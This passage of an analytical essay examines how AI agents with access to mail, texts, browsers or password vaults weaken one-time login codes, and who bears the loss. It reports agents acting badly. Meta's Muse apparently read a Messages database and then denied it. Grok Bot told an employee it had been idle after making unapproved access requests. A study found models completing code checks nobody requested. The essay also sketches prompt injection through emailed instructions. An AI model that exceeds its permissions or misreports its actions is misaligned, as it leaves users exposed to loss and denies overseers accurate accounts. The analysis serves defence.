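Other conveniences weakened phone-based codes before agents did. Konoth, van der Veen and Bos showed in 2016 that synchronisation between phones and computers removed the codes' protection, which relied on the two devices being separate. The user typed a password on the computer and read the code on the phone, so malware on the computer could capture the password but had to wait for the user to type a code.

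Synchronisation removes the separation between the two factors. If a Mac displays the texts that arrive on its owner's iPhone, malware that controls the Mac can capture the password and then read the code without touching the phone. In the access graph, synchronisation adds a line from the computer to the text messages. The password is as strong as before and the owner still has the phone, but the attacker now needs to compromise only one device to get both factors.

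The PCI guidance was equally strict about single devices a year later. It warned that an attacker who controls a device that handles both factors can capture both, and said that when a user receives a code on a phone and submits it from the same phone, the code's value as a second factor is "effectively nullified". But it allowed that strongly isolated hardware or software might preserve independence. NIST, the EU and the card industry thus all accepted that two factors could share a device under some conditions, mostly about isolating one program from another.

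An agent weakens the independence of the two factors more than synchronisation does, mainly because it uses both factors together in its normal work. A synchronised computer only displays the code, and an attacker still has to get malware onto it. An agent can already find the code, match it to a login and type it in, so an attacker who can redirect the agent doesn't have to supply those abilities.

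The agent may also have access to both factors when none of the user's devices does. A connector can send mail from a provider's server to the agent's server while the user's laptop is closed. A fairly natural remedy for the 2016 problem was to turn off synchronisation or read codes on an unsynchronised device. With an agent, the user has to find every way it can reach the code, including indirectly through a vault or a recovery link.

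However, the user chose the agent and can usually see it, whereas malware hides. The user knows that the agent has access to their email and can revoke that access, even if they don't know what else that email lets the agent reach. A person whose computer has malware generally lacks both this knowledge and this control.

### How far independence fails

The two factors are not independent against someone who controls an agent with access to both the shop session and the mailbox. This person gets the code whenever the shop asks for one, so the code is no obstacle. Longer codes wouldn't help, and neither would a shorter expiry time, since the agent needs only seconds.

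A one-time code protects an account from a stranger who has only the password just as well when the owner's agent can read the code. The bots in Google's 2018 data would still have failed if their victims had been using agents.

More recent payment figures are consistent with this, but they don't isolate the effect of authentication. The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026) reports a webinar in which Karl Illing of the consultancy msg for banking said that card payments with strong customer authentication have about half the fraud rate of those without. The two groups differ in other ways. EU rules let providers skip authentication for payments they judge to be low-risk, which should make the unauthenticated group look safer than it otherwise would. Fraud is also far more common when the recipient is outside the European Economic Area, and if many of those payments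 go through without authentication, that would make the unauthenticated group look riskier.

Illing also said that fraud now gets around authentication. In about 70% of credit transfer fraud by volume, someone deceives the customer into making the transfer. The customer has both factors and uses them correctly, but the money goes to a criminal. Independence can't prevent this because it only stops a person who has one factor from getting the other. A hijacked agent is more like the deceived customer than a stolen password, because it also has legitimate access to both factors and uses them for a criminal's benefit.

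"Collapse" is also misleading because only some customers lose the protection. In the invented figures, if one customer in ten has an agent with access to both factors, the average risk across all customers roughly doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The risk is 1.1% for customers with such an agent and stays at 0.1% for everyone else.

However, the stranger and the person who controls the agent can be the same person. A stolen login often consists of a password and the email address that the customer used as a username. The password gets the stranger as far as the code page. The shop sends the code to the email address, and the stranger can write to the same address, hoping that the agent reads the message and obeys it. For a customer with such an agent, the 5% chance of password theft and the 1% chance of hijacking may therefore not be the separate risks that the calculation assumed.

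## How agents come to read the codes

An agent that can read a mailbox may not use the codes in it. In late September 2026, a user asked Dot, OpenAI's personal assistant inside ChatGPT, to sort out some travel arrangements, and a login triggered an emailed code. Dot had access to the mailbox but neither read nor entered the code, so the user had to step in. On 8 November, James Sun of OpenAI's product team announced that Dot could now complete logins with codes sent to a connected mailbox, according to *验证码拦不住个人Agent了* (roughly, "Verification codes can't stop personal agents"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

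The September user had already given Dot access to the mailbox, so the November case differed in what OpenAI had built Dot to do with that access. Access matters even without such a feature, because the codes arrive among messages the agent reads for other reasons.

### Mail connectors

To connect a mailbox, the user signs in with the mail provider and sees a list of the permissions, or scopes, that the agent's maker wants. If the user approves, the provider issues an access token, which the agent uses to search for and fetch messages. xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar*, which documents the connector for the Grok chatbot, says that Grok can search by sender or date and read whole messages, including body text and attachments. The basic connection is read-only, and writing and sending require separate permission.

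A read-only connection stops an agent from sending something foolish or deleting something important. It does not protect one-time codes, because an agent only has to read a code to use it.

Users can't always narrow the permissions. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells people who get an error when connecting Google apps to try again and choose "Select all" on Google's screen. Someone who unticks a permission out of caution may therefore end up back at that screen.

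People who connect their mail this way almost certainly know they have done so, since they had to sign in and approve the access. They are less likely to have thought about codes, because the approval was for "email" and they probably had receipts and meetings in mind. They may also not know when the agent uses the access. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents at NewCore, a security company, made 31 unapproved requests for access to Gmail, Slack and other services over five days. Some came while the owners' laptops were off. xAI attributed the requests to a background check-in feature, which is on by default. NewCore's gateway blocked all of them, and nothing in the report suggests that the bots were looking for codes.

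Emailed codes usually last long enough for an agent to read them through a connector. Nylas, whose software connects programs to mailboxes, says that codes from most services expire after 5 to 15 minutes, and a mail search takes seconds. An agent that is logging in knows a code is coming and can search for it immediately, whereas one that checked the mailbox only every half hour would miss most ten-minute codes.

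### What Dot and Grok Bot do with a connected mailbox

When a site emails a login code, Dot asks the user for permission to use it. The user can allow this once or let Dot fill in codes automatically from then on. According to 凤凰网, one user asked whether "always allow" could apply to a single site and account instead of every login. Others wanted Dot to use passwords from a password manager, and Sun replied that the team was working on it.

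OpenAI gave dots the ability to use saved passwords on 2 December. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's release notes and help pages, says that a dot can sign in to "supported websites" with a login from ChatGPT's password manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on the user's phone. The user has to approve the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI has not published a list of these websites. On the same day, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that dots were available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise.

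If the two features work together as described, a dot can now obtain both the password and the emailed code. The user approves the saved login, but the code may need no further click if they chose "always allow" weeks earlier. Xcelcor also reports that, according to OpenAI, the user must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a more cautious arrangement for the browser that ChatGPT runs on a remote computer. At a login page, ChatGPT pauses and presents a secure form, where the user types the username, password and, if the site requires one, a security code. The help page doesn't mention codes taken from email, so the evidence for that feature is mainly the press account of Sun's post. The form was a recent addition. Notebookcheck reports that shortly before it appeared, OpenAI's documentation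 said the cloud browser would not accept credentials or sign in anywhere.

According to 凤凰网, Dot may still need the user to handle texted codes and complicated image puzzles, and it can't reliably open new accounts on every site.

According to the same article, Grok Bot could read emailed login codes from a connected Gmail or Outlook mailbox before Dot could. Engadget's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta* describes it as a "teammate" that signs in to tools such as Gmail and Salesforce and keeps working while its owner sleeps. SpaceXAI, as Engadget calls xAI, opened the beta in August 2026. AgentMail, which sells inboxes for agents, also says in its *Grok Bot* documentation that a bot can read a connected Gmail or Outlook mailbox without extra setup. Similarly, xAI says the Grok chatbot's Outlook connector can search the user's inbox and send mail.

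Meta chose differently for Muse, its personal agent, and said at launch that the mail connector filters out one-time codes and login links.

### A webmail tab

An agent using a browser that is logged in to webmail can read the codes there without a connector. No permission screen appears, because the mail provider approved the session when the user logged in.

Which mailboxes an agent can read through a browser depends on whose browser it uses. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own cookies and doesn't use the tabs, saved passwords or logins in the user's browser, so it can't read a Gmail tab open in the user's Chrome. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes another browser with its own state, where the user and ChatGPT see the same page and ChatGPT can work across tabs. In either browser, the agent can read webmail only if the user has logged in to it there.

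A user might sign in to webmail in the cloud browser so that ChatGPT can find a receipt. OpenAI says such a login persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the browser's data. If the user asks ChatGPT two weeks later to change something on a shop account, ChatGPT may still be able to read the mailbox that receives the shop's code, even though the user gave it access to find a receipt.

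Other tools copy existing logins in bulk. *How to Authenticate AI Web Agents*, a guide from Browser Use, which makes browser software for agents, gives a terminal command that copies the user's Chrome profile to a browser in the cloud. The profile includes the cookies that keep the user logged in to sites, and a site that receives the right cookie treats the agent as the user. A user who runs the command to let an agent use one shop also copies their webmail session, if there is one. The guide notes that Browserbase, a competing service, can filter the copied cookies by domain, so a user could leave out the webmail cookies.

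An agent that reads codes in a webmail tab can usually enter them before they expire. The codes last for minutes, and switching tabs takes the agent a few seconds, perhaps longer if it works from screenshots.

### Text messages and notifications

An agent that controls a computer can read a code sent by SMS if the owner's texts also appear on that computer. An agent with enough access to the computer's files can also read the database where the messages app stores texts. On a Mac, an app should need a permission called Full Disk Access to do this.

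Users may not connect either setting with login codes. They may have turned on message syncing to type replies on a computer keyboard, years before they installed an agent. Users have to turn on Full Disk Access deliberately in the system settings, but its name suggests documents more than text messages.

An agent that can see the screen or read notifications can get a code without opening the messages app. A phone or computer typically shows the first lines of a new message in a banner, and a code message is short enough for the digits to fit. The agent can get emailed codes the same way if the mail app shows previews. The user may have let the agent read notifications so that it could mention appointments.

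A text synced to the computer usually arrives in time for an agent to use the code. The notification banner disappears after a few seconds, though, so an agent that works from screenshots has to take one while the banner is showing or open the list of past notifications.

### The dispute over Muse

Jason Aten, a journalist at Inc., had trouble telling which of these routes an agent had used, or whether it had permission to use any. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* gives his account. Aten was trying out Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for testing agents. After he discussed the new iPhone 18 Pro with his podcast cohost in the Messages app, Muse suggested an article about the phone and offered to research it.

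Aten asked how Muse knew about the conversation. Muse answered that its Mac app could read incoming notifications and had passed the context to the iPhone app. It denied reading his messages or having access to his chat history. Aten then found that Muse was syncing a local Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He says he never gave Muse Full Disk Access.

Meta says this can't have happened without his permission. NDTV Profit reports that Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said Muse can't access message content unless the user turns on both Full Disk Access and an optional Messages connector. David Singleton, another Meta executive, said that even a bug in the app couldn't bypass these protections and that Muse's explanation about notifications was inaccurate.

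The row number is the best evidence for Aten's account, because an agent that only saw notifications would have no reason to work through so many stored messages. Meta's statement about the permissions doesn't contradict this evidence. If Muse was reading the database, then either the permissions were on without Aten realising, or Muse got around them in a way Meta considers impossible. A record of which permissions were active on the Mac at the time could settle the matter, but neither report mentions one.

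Both sides agree that Muse's own explanation was unreliable. Cybernews describes something similar at NewCore, where an employee asked Grok Bot about its overnight requests and it replied that it had been idle. So asking an agent is a poor way to find out what it can read.

Neither report says that Muse read a one-time code. But a Messages database includes any texted codes the owner hasn't deleted, and new ones as they arrive. If Muse had been reading notifications, as it claimed, it could have seen new codes in the previews. Keeping codes from Muse would require changing a different setting in each case, and Aten couldn't tell which case applied.

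### Authenticator codes and the vault

An authenticator code doesn't arrive in any mailbox, so an agent has to read it off the app's display or compute it from the secret key.

The simplest way to give an agent the key is to paste it into the instructions, as Browser Use's developer page *2FA* explains. When setting up the authenticator app, the user also copies the secret key, which sites usually show under "manual entry". The user then puts the key in the prompt, and the agent runs a few lines of Python to compute the current code. The page's example includes the username and password in the same prompt, so a log of that prompt would reveal both factors.

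With this route, the user knows what they gave the agent, though they may not realise that a key differs from a code. The page warns developers to supply the secret and "NOT the 6-digit code", because a single code would not work at the next login.

The agent can also get the code from a credential vault. Browser Use's guide says that Kernel, another browser service for agents, connects to a 1Password vault, finds the entry whose web address matches the login page and fills in the credentials. If the entry includes a TOTP key, Kernel supplies the code as well. A user who connected the vault for its passwords may not remember which entries also have keys.

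Expiry matters more for these codes than for emailed ones, but the agent can choose when to compute them. If it computes a code and then spends a minute finding the right box, the service may reject the code. Browser Use's guide avoids this by putting a placeholder in the agent's instructions. The software replaces the placeholder with a fresh code at the moment of typing, so the model doesn't see the code.

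#### Whether to keep both in one vault

Before agents could use vaults, people already disagreed about storing TOTP keys next to passwords. The case for doing so is that the code still stops a thief who has only the password. A vault also makes codes less of a nuisance, and keeping the key there is much better than never turning on the second factor. A user whose only copy of the key is on a phone can also lose access to the account if the phone is lost.

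Critics reply that anyone who gets into the vault has both the password and the key, so the account effectively has one factor. The card industry's 2017 guidance supports this view, but NIST allows keys in synchronised stores that meet its requirements.

Both sides are right about the attacker they have in mind, but they disagree about how likely each attacker is. Suppose that in a year there is a 5% chance that someone steals a user's password for one site, a 0.5% chance that someone breaks into the vault and a 2% chance that someone copies a key kept only on the phone. The vault holds the site's password in every case. Suppose also that an agent has standing access to the vault, with a 1% chance that an outsider hijacks the agent. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the events as unrelated and ignores phishers who relay codes.

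| Where the TOTP key is | Chance of losing the account, no agent | With an agent that can use the vault |
|---|---|---|
| No second factor | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| In the vault | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Only on the phone | 0.11% | 0.13% |

Without the agent, adding a second factor with its key in the vault removes most of the risk. Moving the key to the phone removes less than half a percentage point more, and a user could reasonably decide that this isn't worth the trouble. With the agent, moving the key from the vault to the phone removes about 1.4 percentage points. A key in the vault is still much better than no second factor, but the agent makes the critics' argument stronger.

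The agent makes this difference because of how it opens the vault. A person unlocks a vault on their own device, and it locks again later. Browser Use's guide connects its agents through a 1Password service account, a credential that lets a program fetch entries without a person unlocking the vault. The master password was a good part of the reason to trust the vault with both factors, but it doesn't protect against someone who controls that program.

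Some setups require a person to approve the login instead of giving the agent standing access. According to the guide, Browserbase's 1Password integration sends a prompt to the user's device each time the agent needs credentials, and the user approves with a fingerprint or the master password. OpenAI's 1Password connection also requires the user to choose a login, check the website's address and approve it, but OpenAI's dot then stays signed in without further approval.

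Keeping the key on the phone also prevents the agent from logging in alone, so the user who delegated the task has to type the code. The table does not list this drawback.

### An inbox or phone number for the agent

An agent can also have its own email address, so that no one needs to give it access to a personal mailbox and it receives only messages sent to that address. Hall (2026), in *Grok Bot just got its own email address*, reported on 9 October that xAI had given Grok Bot one. Browser Use gives each agent session a unique address by default. Ravi's *Grok Bot returning 2FA* advertises an inbox, a phone number and a vault for a bot, so that it can read codes sent by email or phone and submit them without handing over to a person.

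Users are more likely to understand this kind of access than the others, because they or their developer set up the agent's address, but they may think less about what happens afterwards. If the agent opens an account with its own address, the service will also send later codes, security warnings and password resets there. The user then depends on the agent's inbox to get back into an account they think of as theirs.

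An agent that can read its inbox may still fail to log in. 凤凰网 describes one user's attempt in October to have Grok Bot open accounts at three AI services using the bot's own email address. The bot succeeded at Perplexity. Claude's message contained a login button instead of a code, and the bot didn't get the link behind it. ChatGPT accepted the registration but disabled the account within half an hour, for unknown reasons. Neither obstacle involved reading a code, though one user's test is little evidence of how often such problems occur.

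The agent's inbox can also receive codes for existing accounts. Browser Use suggests that customers set up a rule that forwards all mail from a particular service to an inbox the agent can read. This keeps the customer's other mail private and gives the agent much less access than a connector would. But because the rule selects mail by sender, it also forwards the service's password-reset links. If the sender is a bank, as in the documentation's example, the agent may be able to reset the bank password as well as read the codes.

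#### How a program picks out the code

Nylas's developer instructions describe the steps between receiving a message and submitting the code. They are written for an agent with its own mailbox, so there is "no human inbox in the middle".

1. Nylas alerts the developer's program whenever a message arrives.
2. The program checks whether the sender's address matches the service and whether the subject contains a word such as "code" or "verification".
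3. It fetches the message, removes the formatting and looks for digits after a phrase such as "your code is". If it finds none, it looks for any six-digit number, and then for any number of four to eight digits.
4. If nothing matches, it sends up to 4,000 characters of the message to a small language model and asks only for the code.
5. It passes the code to the login process, which has been waiting for up to 60 seconds.

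The agent's own language model may therefore never read the email. Ordinary pattern matching finds most codes, which is cheap and quick.

The instructions also show how this can go wrong. If the email takes 70 seconds to arrive, the login process has already timed out, although the code would have been valid for several more minutes. If the process then requests another code, the inbox soon holds two, and the older one may no longer work, so Nylas tells developers to sort by time and use the newest. The program can also submit the wrong text when a code mixes letters and digits. If the message includes a 2026 copyright notice, the search for any four-digit number finds "2026", and the program submits it without calling the language model.

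Nylas tells developers to treat codes as credentials and never write them to a log. It also tells them to limit repeated requests, because a program that keeps asking for codes looks much the same as an attack to the service, which may block the program's address.

### What developers' tools recommend

Developers often prefer other methods to having an agent read the code. On its page about two-factor logins, Browser Use writes that they "block automated logins" and lists four workarounds. The one it rates as simplest avoids the code. A person or the agent logs in once, the software saves the cookies, and later sessions start already logged in. This works until the cookies expire, which takes months on some sites and a day on others.

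In the next simplest method, the agent enters the username and password, then pauses before the code. A person opens a live view of the browser, types the code and lets the agent continue. Browser Use recommends this for one-off tasks and complicated logins. It also suggests that companies building agents for customers have each customer log in once this way, so that the agent can reuse the session.

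Browser Use rates both reading codes from an inbox and computing them from a TOTP key as more complex. It still recommends putting the TOTP key in the prompt for developers who automate their own accounts and find that the cookies expire too often, and for anyone who needs "fully autonomous 2FA without any human".

A developer whose program has stopped at a login page sees the code as a missing input, and the documentation explains how to supply it. But the service may have asked for the code to check that a person was there. Only pausing for a person to enter the code confirms this, and only at the first login if the agent then saves the session. Browser Use's guide gives a fair reason for the workarounds: no login system designed for agents has been widely adopted.

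The table shows which routes let an agent get each type of code. "Yes" means the route is enough to get the code, unless the agent's maker has blocked it.

| Route | Emailed code | Texted code | Authenticator code | What the user may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail connector | Yes | No, unless texts are copied to email | No | Read-only access includes codes |
| Webmail tab | Yes | No, unless texts are copied to email | No | The login may remain from an earlier task |
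| Texts mirrored to a computer | No | Yes | No | Syncing may predate the agent |
| Notifications | Yes, if mail previews are on | Yes, if text previews are on | No | A preview can show the whole code |
| Vault with the TOTP key | Only if the vault also opens the mailbox | No | Yes | The key may be in the same entry as the password |
| Inbox made for the agent | Yes, for mail sent or forwarded there | No | No | Password resets may go there too |
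| Phone number made for the agent | No | Yes, for accounts that use the number | No | Later recovery codes may go to that number |

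## Whether the user's permission makes the check valid

An agent that can read a code may also have its user's permission to enter it. A supporter of delegation could argue that this is all the check needs:

1. A user may appoint someone to act for them.
2. The user let the agent read the mailbox.
3. Permission to read mail includes permission to use the codes in it.
4. Entering the correct code satisfies the service's check.
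5. So the service has what it asked for.

The argument is sound for some users and some services. But the user's permission mainly determines whether the agent has wronged the user. The service receives only the digits, so it cannot tell whether the user gave permission.

### Appointing someone to act

People often appoint others to act for them, as the director did with the assistant who books flights. The law also lets people act through software, so a purchase isn't void just because an agent made it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what the programs did.

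An AI agent doesn't need to be an agent in the legal sense for the user's permission to count. In the usual American definition, an agent consents to act for someone else and owes that person loyalty and care, and it is doubtful that a program can do either. But if the program is only a tool, what it does counts as the user's own act, much like a payment the user scheduled. The drawback is that the tool's mistakes also count as the user's own.

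A better objection is that an appointment doesn't bind anyone else. A gym member can lend a friend their membership card, but the gym doesn't have to let the friend in. Likewise, an agreement between the user and the agent's maker doesn't bind the shop. Some services accept delegates, and OpenAI's help page on login checks mentions "someone you authorize", but other services don't.

EU payment law lets customers delegate to licensed firms called payment initiation service providers. These firms can start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's explicit consent, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's description of the UK version. According to an EBA answer reposted on nocash.ro, banks must let these firms rely on all the authentication procedures the bank offers the customer. So the law already allows a licensed third party between the customer and the check if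 the customer consents.

It is unclear where AI agents fit in the EU and UK payment rules. According to the law firm Ashurst, both sets of rules recognise a commercial agent who acts for the person paying, but neither was written with AI in mind for that role. It is also unclear whether the company behind an AI agent needs a payment initiation licence.

### From reading mail to using codes

A user who approved a connector has normally given the agent permission to read the mailbox. Permission is less clear if the agent is using a webmail login left over from an earlier task, or if the user and the agent's maker dispute which permissions were on, as Aten and Meta did. An employee who connects a work mailbox may also be granting access that only the employer can grant.

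The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that permission to read mail includes permission to use the codes in it. A secretary who is allowed to open her employer's post may find a new bank card there, but that doesn't allow her to spend money with it.

A supporter of delegation could reply that the secretary had no errand that needed the card. If a user tells an agent to buy a kettle and the shop emails a code at checkout, the user surely wants the agent to enter it. An instruction to do something normally includes permission for the ordinary steps involved.

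This reply is convincing, but the permission here comes from the request for the kettle. The agent had access to the mailbox before that request, and the access alone didn't entitle it to use any code. The reply also applies only to ordinary steps. Some checks exist to make the user approve something in person, perhaps because the user set them up for that purpose. An agent that enters the code for such a check overrides its user, even if doing so helps finish the task.

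OpenAI evidently treats permission to read a mailbox as separate from permission to use a code found there, since Dot asks before it uses a code from a mailbox it can already read. Agents don't reliably make this distinction. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested, when they had access to the owner's mailbox, sometimes completed an emailed-code check that nobody had asked them to complete. A code entered by an agent is therefore poor evidence that the user gave permission to use it.

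### Whether the correct code is enough

The page accepts a correct code, but whether the code serves the purpose of the check depends on the service. If a shop only wants to keep out people with stolen passwords, the check still works when a customer's agent enters the code on the customer's behalf. But a shop that wants to know whether the customer is present, or whether the customer wants this particular change, can't learn either from the code.

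The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) gives some support to the view that the user's permission makes the check valid. It defines authentication as a procedure for verifying a user's identity or "the validity of the use of a specific payment instrument", as nocash.ro quotes it. If the user authorised the agent, the agent's use of the instrument was arguably valid. But the bank still has to verify this, and the code doesn't show whether the agent had permission, since the agent would submit the same six digits either way.

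The supporter can also point out that the service chose codes because they are cheap and familiar, even though it knew that people could forward them or read them aloud. If it needed the customer in person, it should have asked for something that only the customer could supply.

The user's permission is a good answer to the charge that the user cheated, because a user who openly delegates a purchase hasn't deceived the shop in any way that matters to it. It is a weaker answer for services that objected in advance, as many do, since messages containing codes commonly tell the recipient not to share them with anyone. A service that chose a weak check may have only itself to blame, but even with the user's permission, it still doesn't know who entered the code.

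### Three permissions and three tasks

A user can give an agent at least three permissions: to read mail, to use a code for this login, and to use codes from now on. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these as a single permission. The table applies each one to a purchase, a password change and a bank transfer.

| Task | May read mail | May use a code for this login | May use codes from now on |
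|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a kettle the user asked for | The request to buy probably covers the code | Covers logging in, and the request probably covers a second code at the checkout | Covers both codes |
| Changing the shop password | Doesn't cover the code | Covers logging in but not the change | Covers the change, if taken literally |
| Sending a bank transfer | Doesn't cover the code | Covers logging in but not the payment | Covers every transfer, if taken literally |

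Buying a kettle is the easiest case for delegation. The user has said what they want, the loss is limited to the price, and the shop will often accept a return. Even if the agent buys the wrong kettle, the user still controls the account.

A password change affects who controls the account afterwards. Suppose the user asks the agent to check on an order and lets it use the login code. The agent sees a notice recommending a new password and tries to set one, so the shop emails a second code, which comes from the same address and looks much like the first. The user gave permission to log in and check the order, which doesn't cover using this second code. But if the agent asks, "May I use the code from your email?", the user may well say yes without realizing that this code approves a password change.

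A user can directly request a bank transfer without knowing which account will receive the money. A user who says "pay the plumber" has approved a payment, but the agent probably takes the account number from an email, and the user hasn't seen it. Permission to use the bank's code is informed only if the user knows the recipient and the amount when they give it. OpenAI reportedly makes the user take over for password changes and transfers, the two tasks in the table where permission to log in is least adequate.

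### Permission to use codes from now on

A standing permission that isn't limited to one site covers, on its face, every code that arrives in the mailbox. Suppose 40 services send codes to a user's address, each for three actions: logging in, changing contact details and resetting the password. The user clicks "always allow" while the agent is logging in to an airline. They have one site and one action in mind, but the permission covers 120 combinations. If the user opens accounts with five more such services, it covers 135, and nobody has asked the user again. The numbers are invented, but the permission does grow as a user opens more accounts.

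Most users presumably mean something narrower, such as "use whatever codes you need for the things I ask you to do". With that permission, the agent doesn't have to ask before using each code, but the user still has to request each task. This is sensible for someone who gives the agent specific errands.

The user's permission protects them less when the tasks are open-ended. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* gives the example of an agent told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. The law firm describes the resulting payments as the product of a system interpreting "a standing set of objectives". If the agent also has standing permission to use codes, it can send a payment that the user neither asked for individually nor saw. The user will have approved only the general instruction and the general permission, perhaps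 months apart.

Payment systems have long allowed standing permissions, but usually with limits. US rules define a preauthorised transfer as one that the customer approves in advance "to recur at substantially regular intervals" (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*). A monthly electricity bill qualifies, but purchases an agent makes whenever it finds a bargain probably don't. For agents, The Payments Association, a trade body, describes a model called "Delegated Autopay", in which the customer sets rules such as a maximum amount, a category of goods or a geographical area.

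The UK's finance ministry, HM Treasury, is considering a right for payment initiation firms to lodge a mandate with the customer's bank for a series of payments. The bank would then have its own record of the permission. An "Always allow" permission is recorded only in the agent's own system, so a site that receives a code can't check whether the permission covers that code.

A standing permission for codes could have similar limits. It could name the site, the account and the kind of action, and expire after a month. Users of Dot have asked for a version limited to one site and account. That would remove most of the 120 combinations in the example, but password resets would still need a separate rule.

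### What the service can and can't record

When the agent enters a code at the shop, the shop's log might look like this:

```
14:02:11   code sent to registered email address
14:02:19   correct code received
14:02:19   user verified, delivery address changed
```

The log would be the same whether the customer typed the code, the customer had just approved its use, the agent was relying on an "always allow" from last spring, or nobody had given permission. The first two lines record events. "User verified" is a conclusion the shop draws from them, but in a dispute it may be mistaken for a third event. The eight-second delay suggests software entered the code, though a person whose phone fills in codes automatically can be just as quick.

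Suppose the customer says they never asked for the change. The agent's maker may have a record of what the customer approved, but the shop can't see it. Banks have the same problem with payments. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

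Because of this uncertainty, the service may hold an honest customer responsible for something the agent did alone, or have to compensate a customer who approved a purchase, regretted it and blamed the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues consider the second kind of customer. They also report that banks have started to block agents or limit them to viewing accounts because they can't tell authorised agents from rogue ones. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* likewise describes major banks as moving to keep agents out of customer accounts.

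For the user, a ban on delegated codes defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. Someone who asks an agent to update their accounts during a meeting would come back to find it waiting at the first code. Other users need the help, for example because they have trouble reading a phone screen. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* argues that authentication has to work without repeated user intervention, and warns that badly designed consent steps lead to failed payments and abandoned transactions.

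The user can fairly add that most services offer no separate way for a delegate to log in, so an honest user's agent has to use the code page and will look like the user. This is a strong reason for services to create a separate login for delegates, but it doesn't justify treating the code as proof of delegation, because a user may need help without having authorized the particular agent that enters the code.

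### Who bears the loss in the United States

Permission matters most when money has gone missing. In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, govern electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer loses at most $50, or $500 if they are slower to report it. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised.

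Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. This definition excludes transfers made by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, which is "a card, code, or other means of access" to the account that the consumer can use to make transfers. The term seems broad enough to include a one-time code, at least in combination with a password. The CFPB commentary gives the example of a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker an access device and authority to make transfers, and that person then exceeds the authority. The consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

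How the exclusion applies to an agent depends on what happened.

| What happened | Does the exclusion apply? | Is this settled? |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives an agent the bank login and lets it pay bills, and it pays too much | Probably, until the user notifies the bank | Fairly settled |
| A caller posing as the bank tricks the user into reading out a texted code | No | Yes |
| The user lets an agent view balances and read mail, and it makes a payment nobody asked for | It depends on what counts as furnishing an access device | No |
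| An outsider takes over the agent and sends money | It depends on who made the transfer | No |

The law firm Goodwin calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). On Goodwin's reading, users who give their bank login to another person or to a program are responsible for the resulting payments, unless they had already told the bank to stop or the bank didn't follow its own security procedures.

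Applying the exclusion to software raises a technical problem, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. If a company runs the agent, a bank can argue that the customer furnished the access device to the company. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, there may be no such company, but the bank can argue that the agent is the user's tool and that the user made the transfer. Either way, the user probably bears the loss when an agent that was allowed to make payments makes a bad one.

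Regulation E also requires the user to notify the bank that the permission has ended. Disconnecting the agent in its own settings stops it from using that connection but doesn't notify the bank. If the agent has kept the login, the user may still be liable for what it does.

According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer whom a caller tricks into sharing account information, including a texted confirmation code, has not furnished an access device. Carelessness also doesn't increase the consumer's liability. The CFPB gives the example of a person who writes their PIN on their debit card.

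The PIN example is also relevant when an agent makes a payment nobody asked for. The bank would say that the user gave the agent access to both the account and the mailbox, and that the text of the exclusion requires only that the user furnished the device. The user could answer that the commentary describes someone who was also given authority to make transfers, which this agent was not. They could add that connecting a mailbox without thinking about codes is carelessness, like writing the PIN on the card. The user's argument seems better if they never gave the agent permission to make payments. If the agent had permission for some payments and made others, the bank's position is much stronger.

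The closest official example to a hijacked agent involves a consumer who shares account details with a merchant, lender or employer. If someone hacks that company and uses the details to send money, the CFPB treats the transfer as unauthorised, even though the consumer shared the details with the company. An agent's maker is arguably in the company's position. But the hacker in the example uses stolen details, whereas an outsider who misleads an agent may never see the account details, because the agent makes the transfer itself. The CFPB gave this guidance in 2021, before consumers had such agents, and it is hard to say how a court would rule.

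So Goodwin's "largely settled" seems right for users who let an agent make payments, but too confident for other cases. Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), warns that banks may unwittingly take on the risk of agents' mistakes, since Regulation E requires them to correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. That may read "incorrect" too broadly, because a bank that sends exactly what the agent ordered hasn't obviously made an incorrect transfer.

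The longer text of Goodwin's alert in Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes different rules for other payments. A credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the cardholder can dispute goods that they didn't accept or didn't receive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss. For business payments and wire transfers, the bank and the customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company that has agreed to such a procedure, and whose agent can complete it, therefore has much less protection than a consumer.

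### Credentials and contract terms

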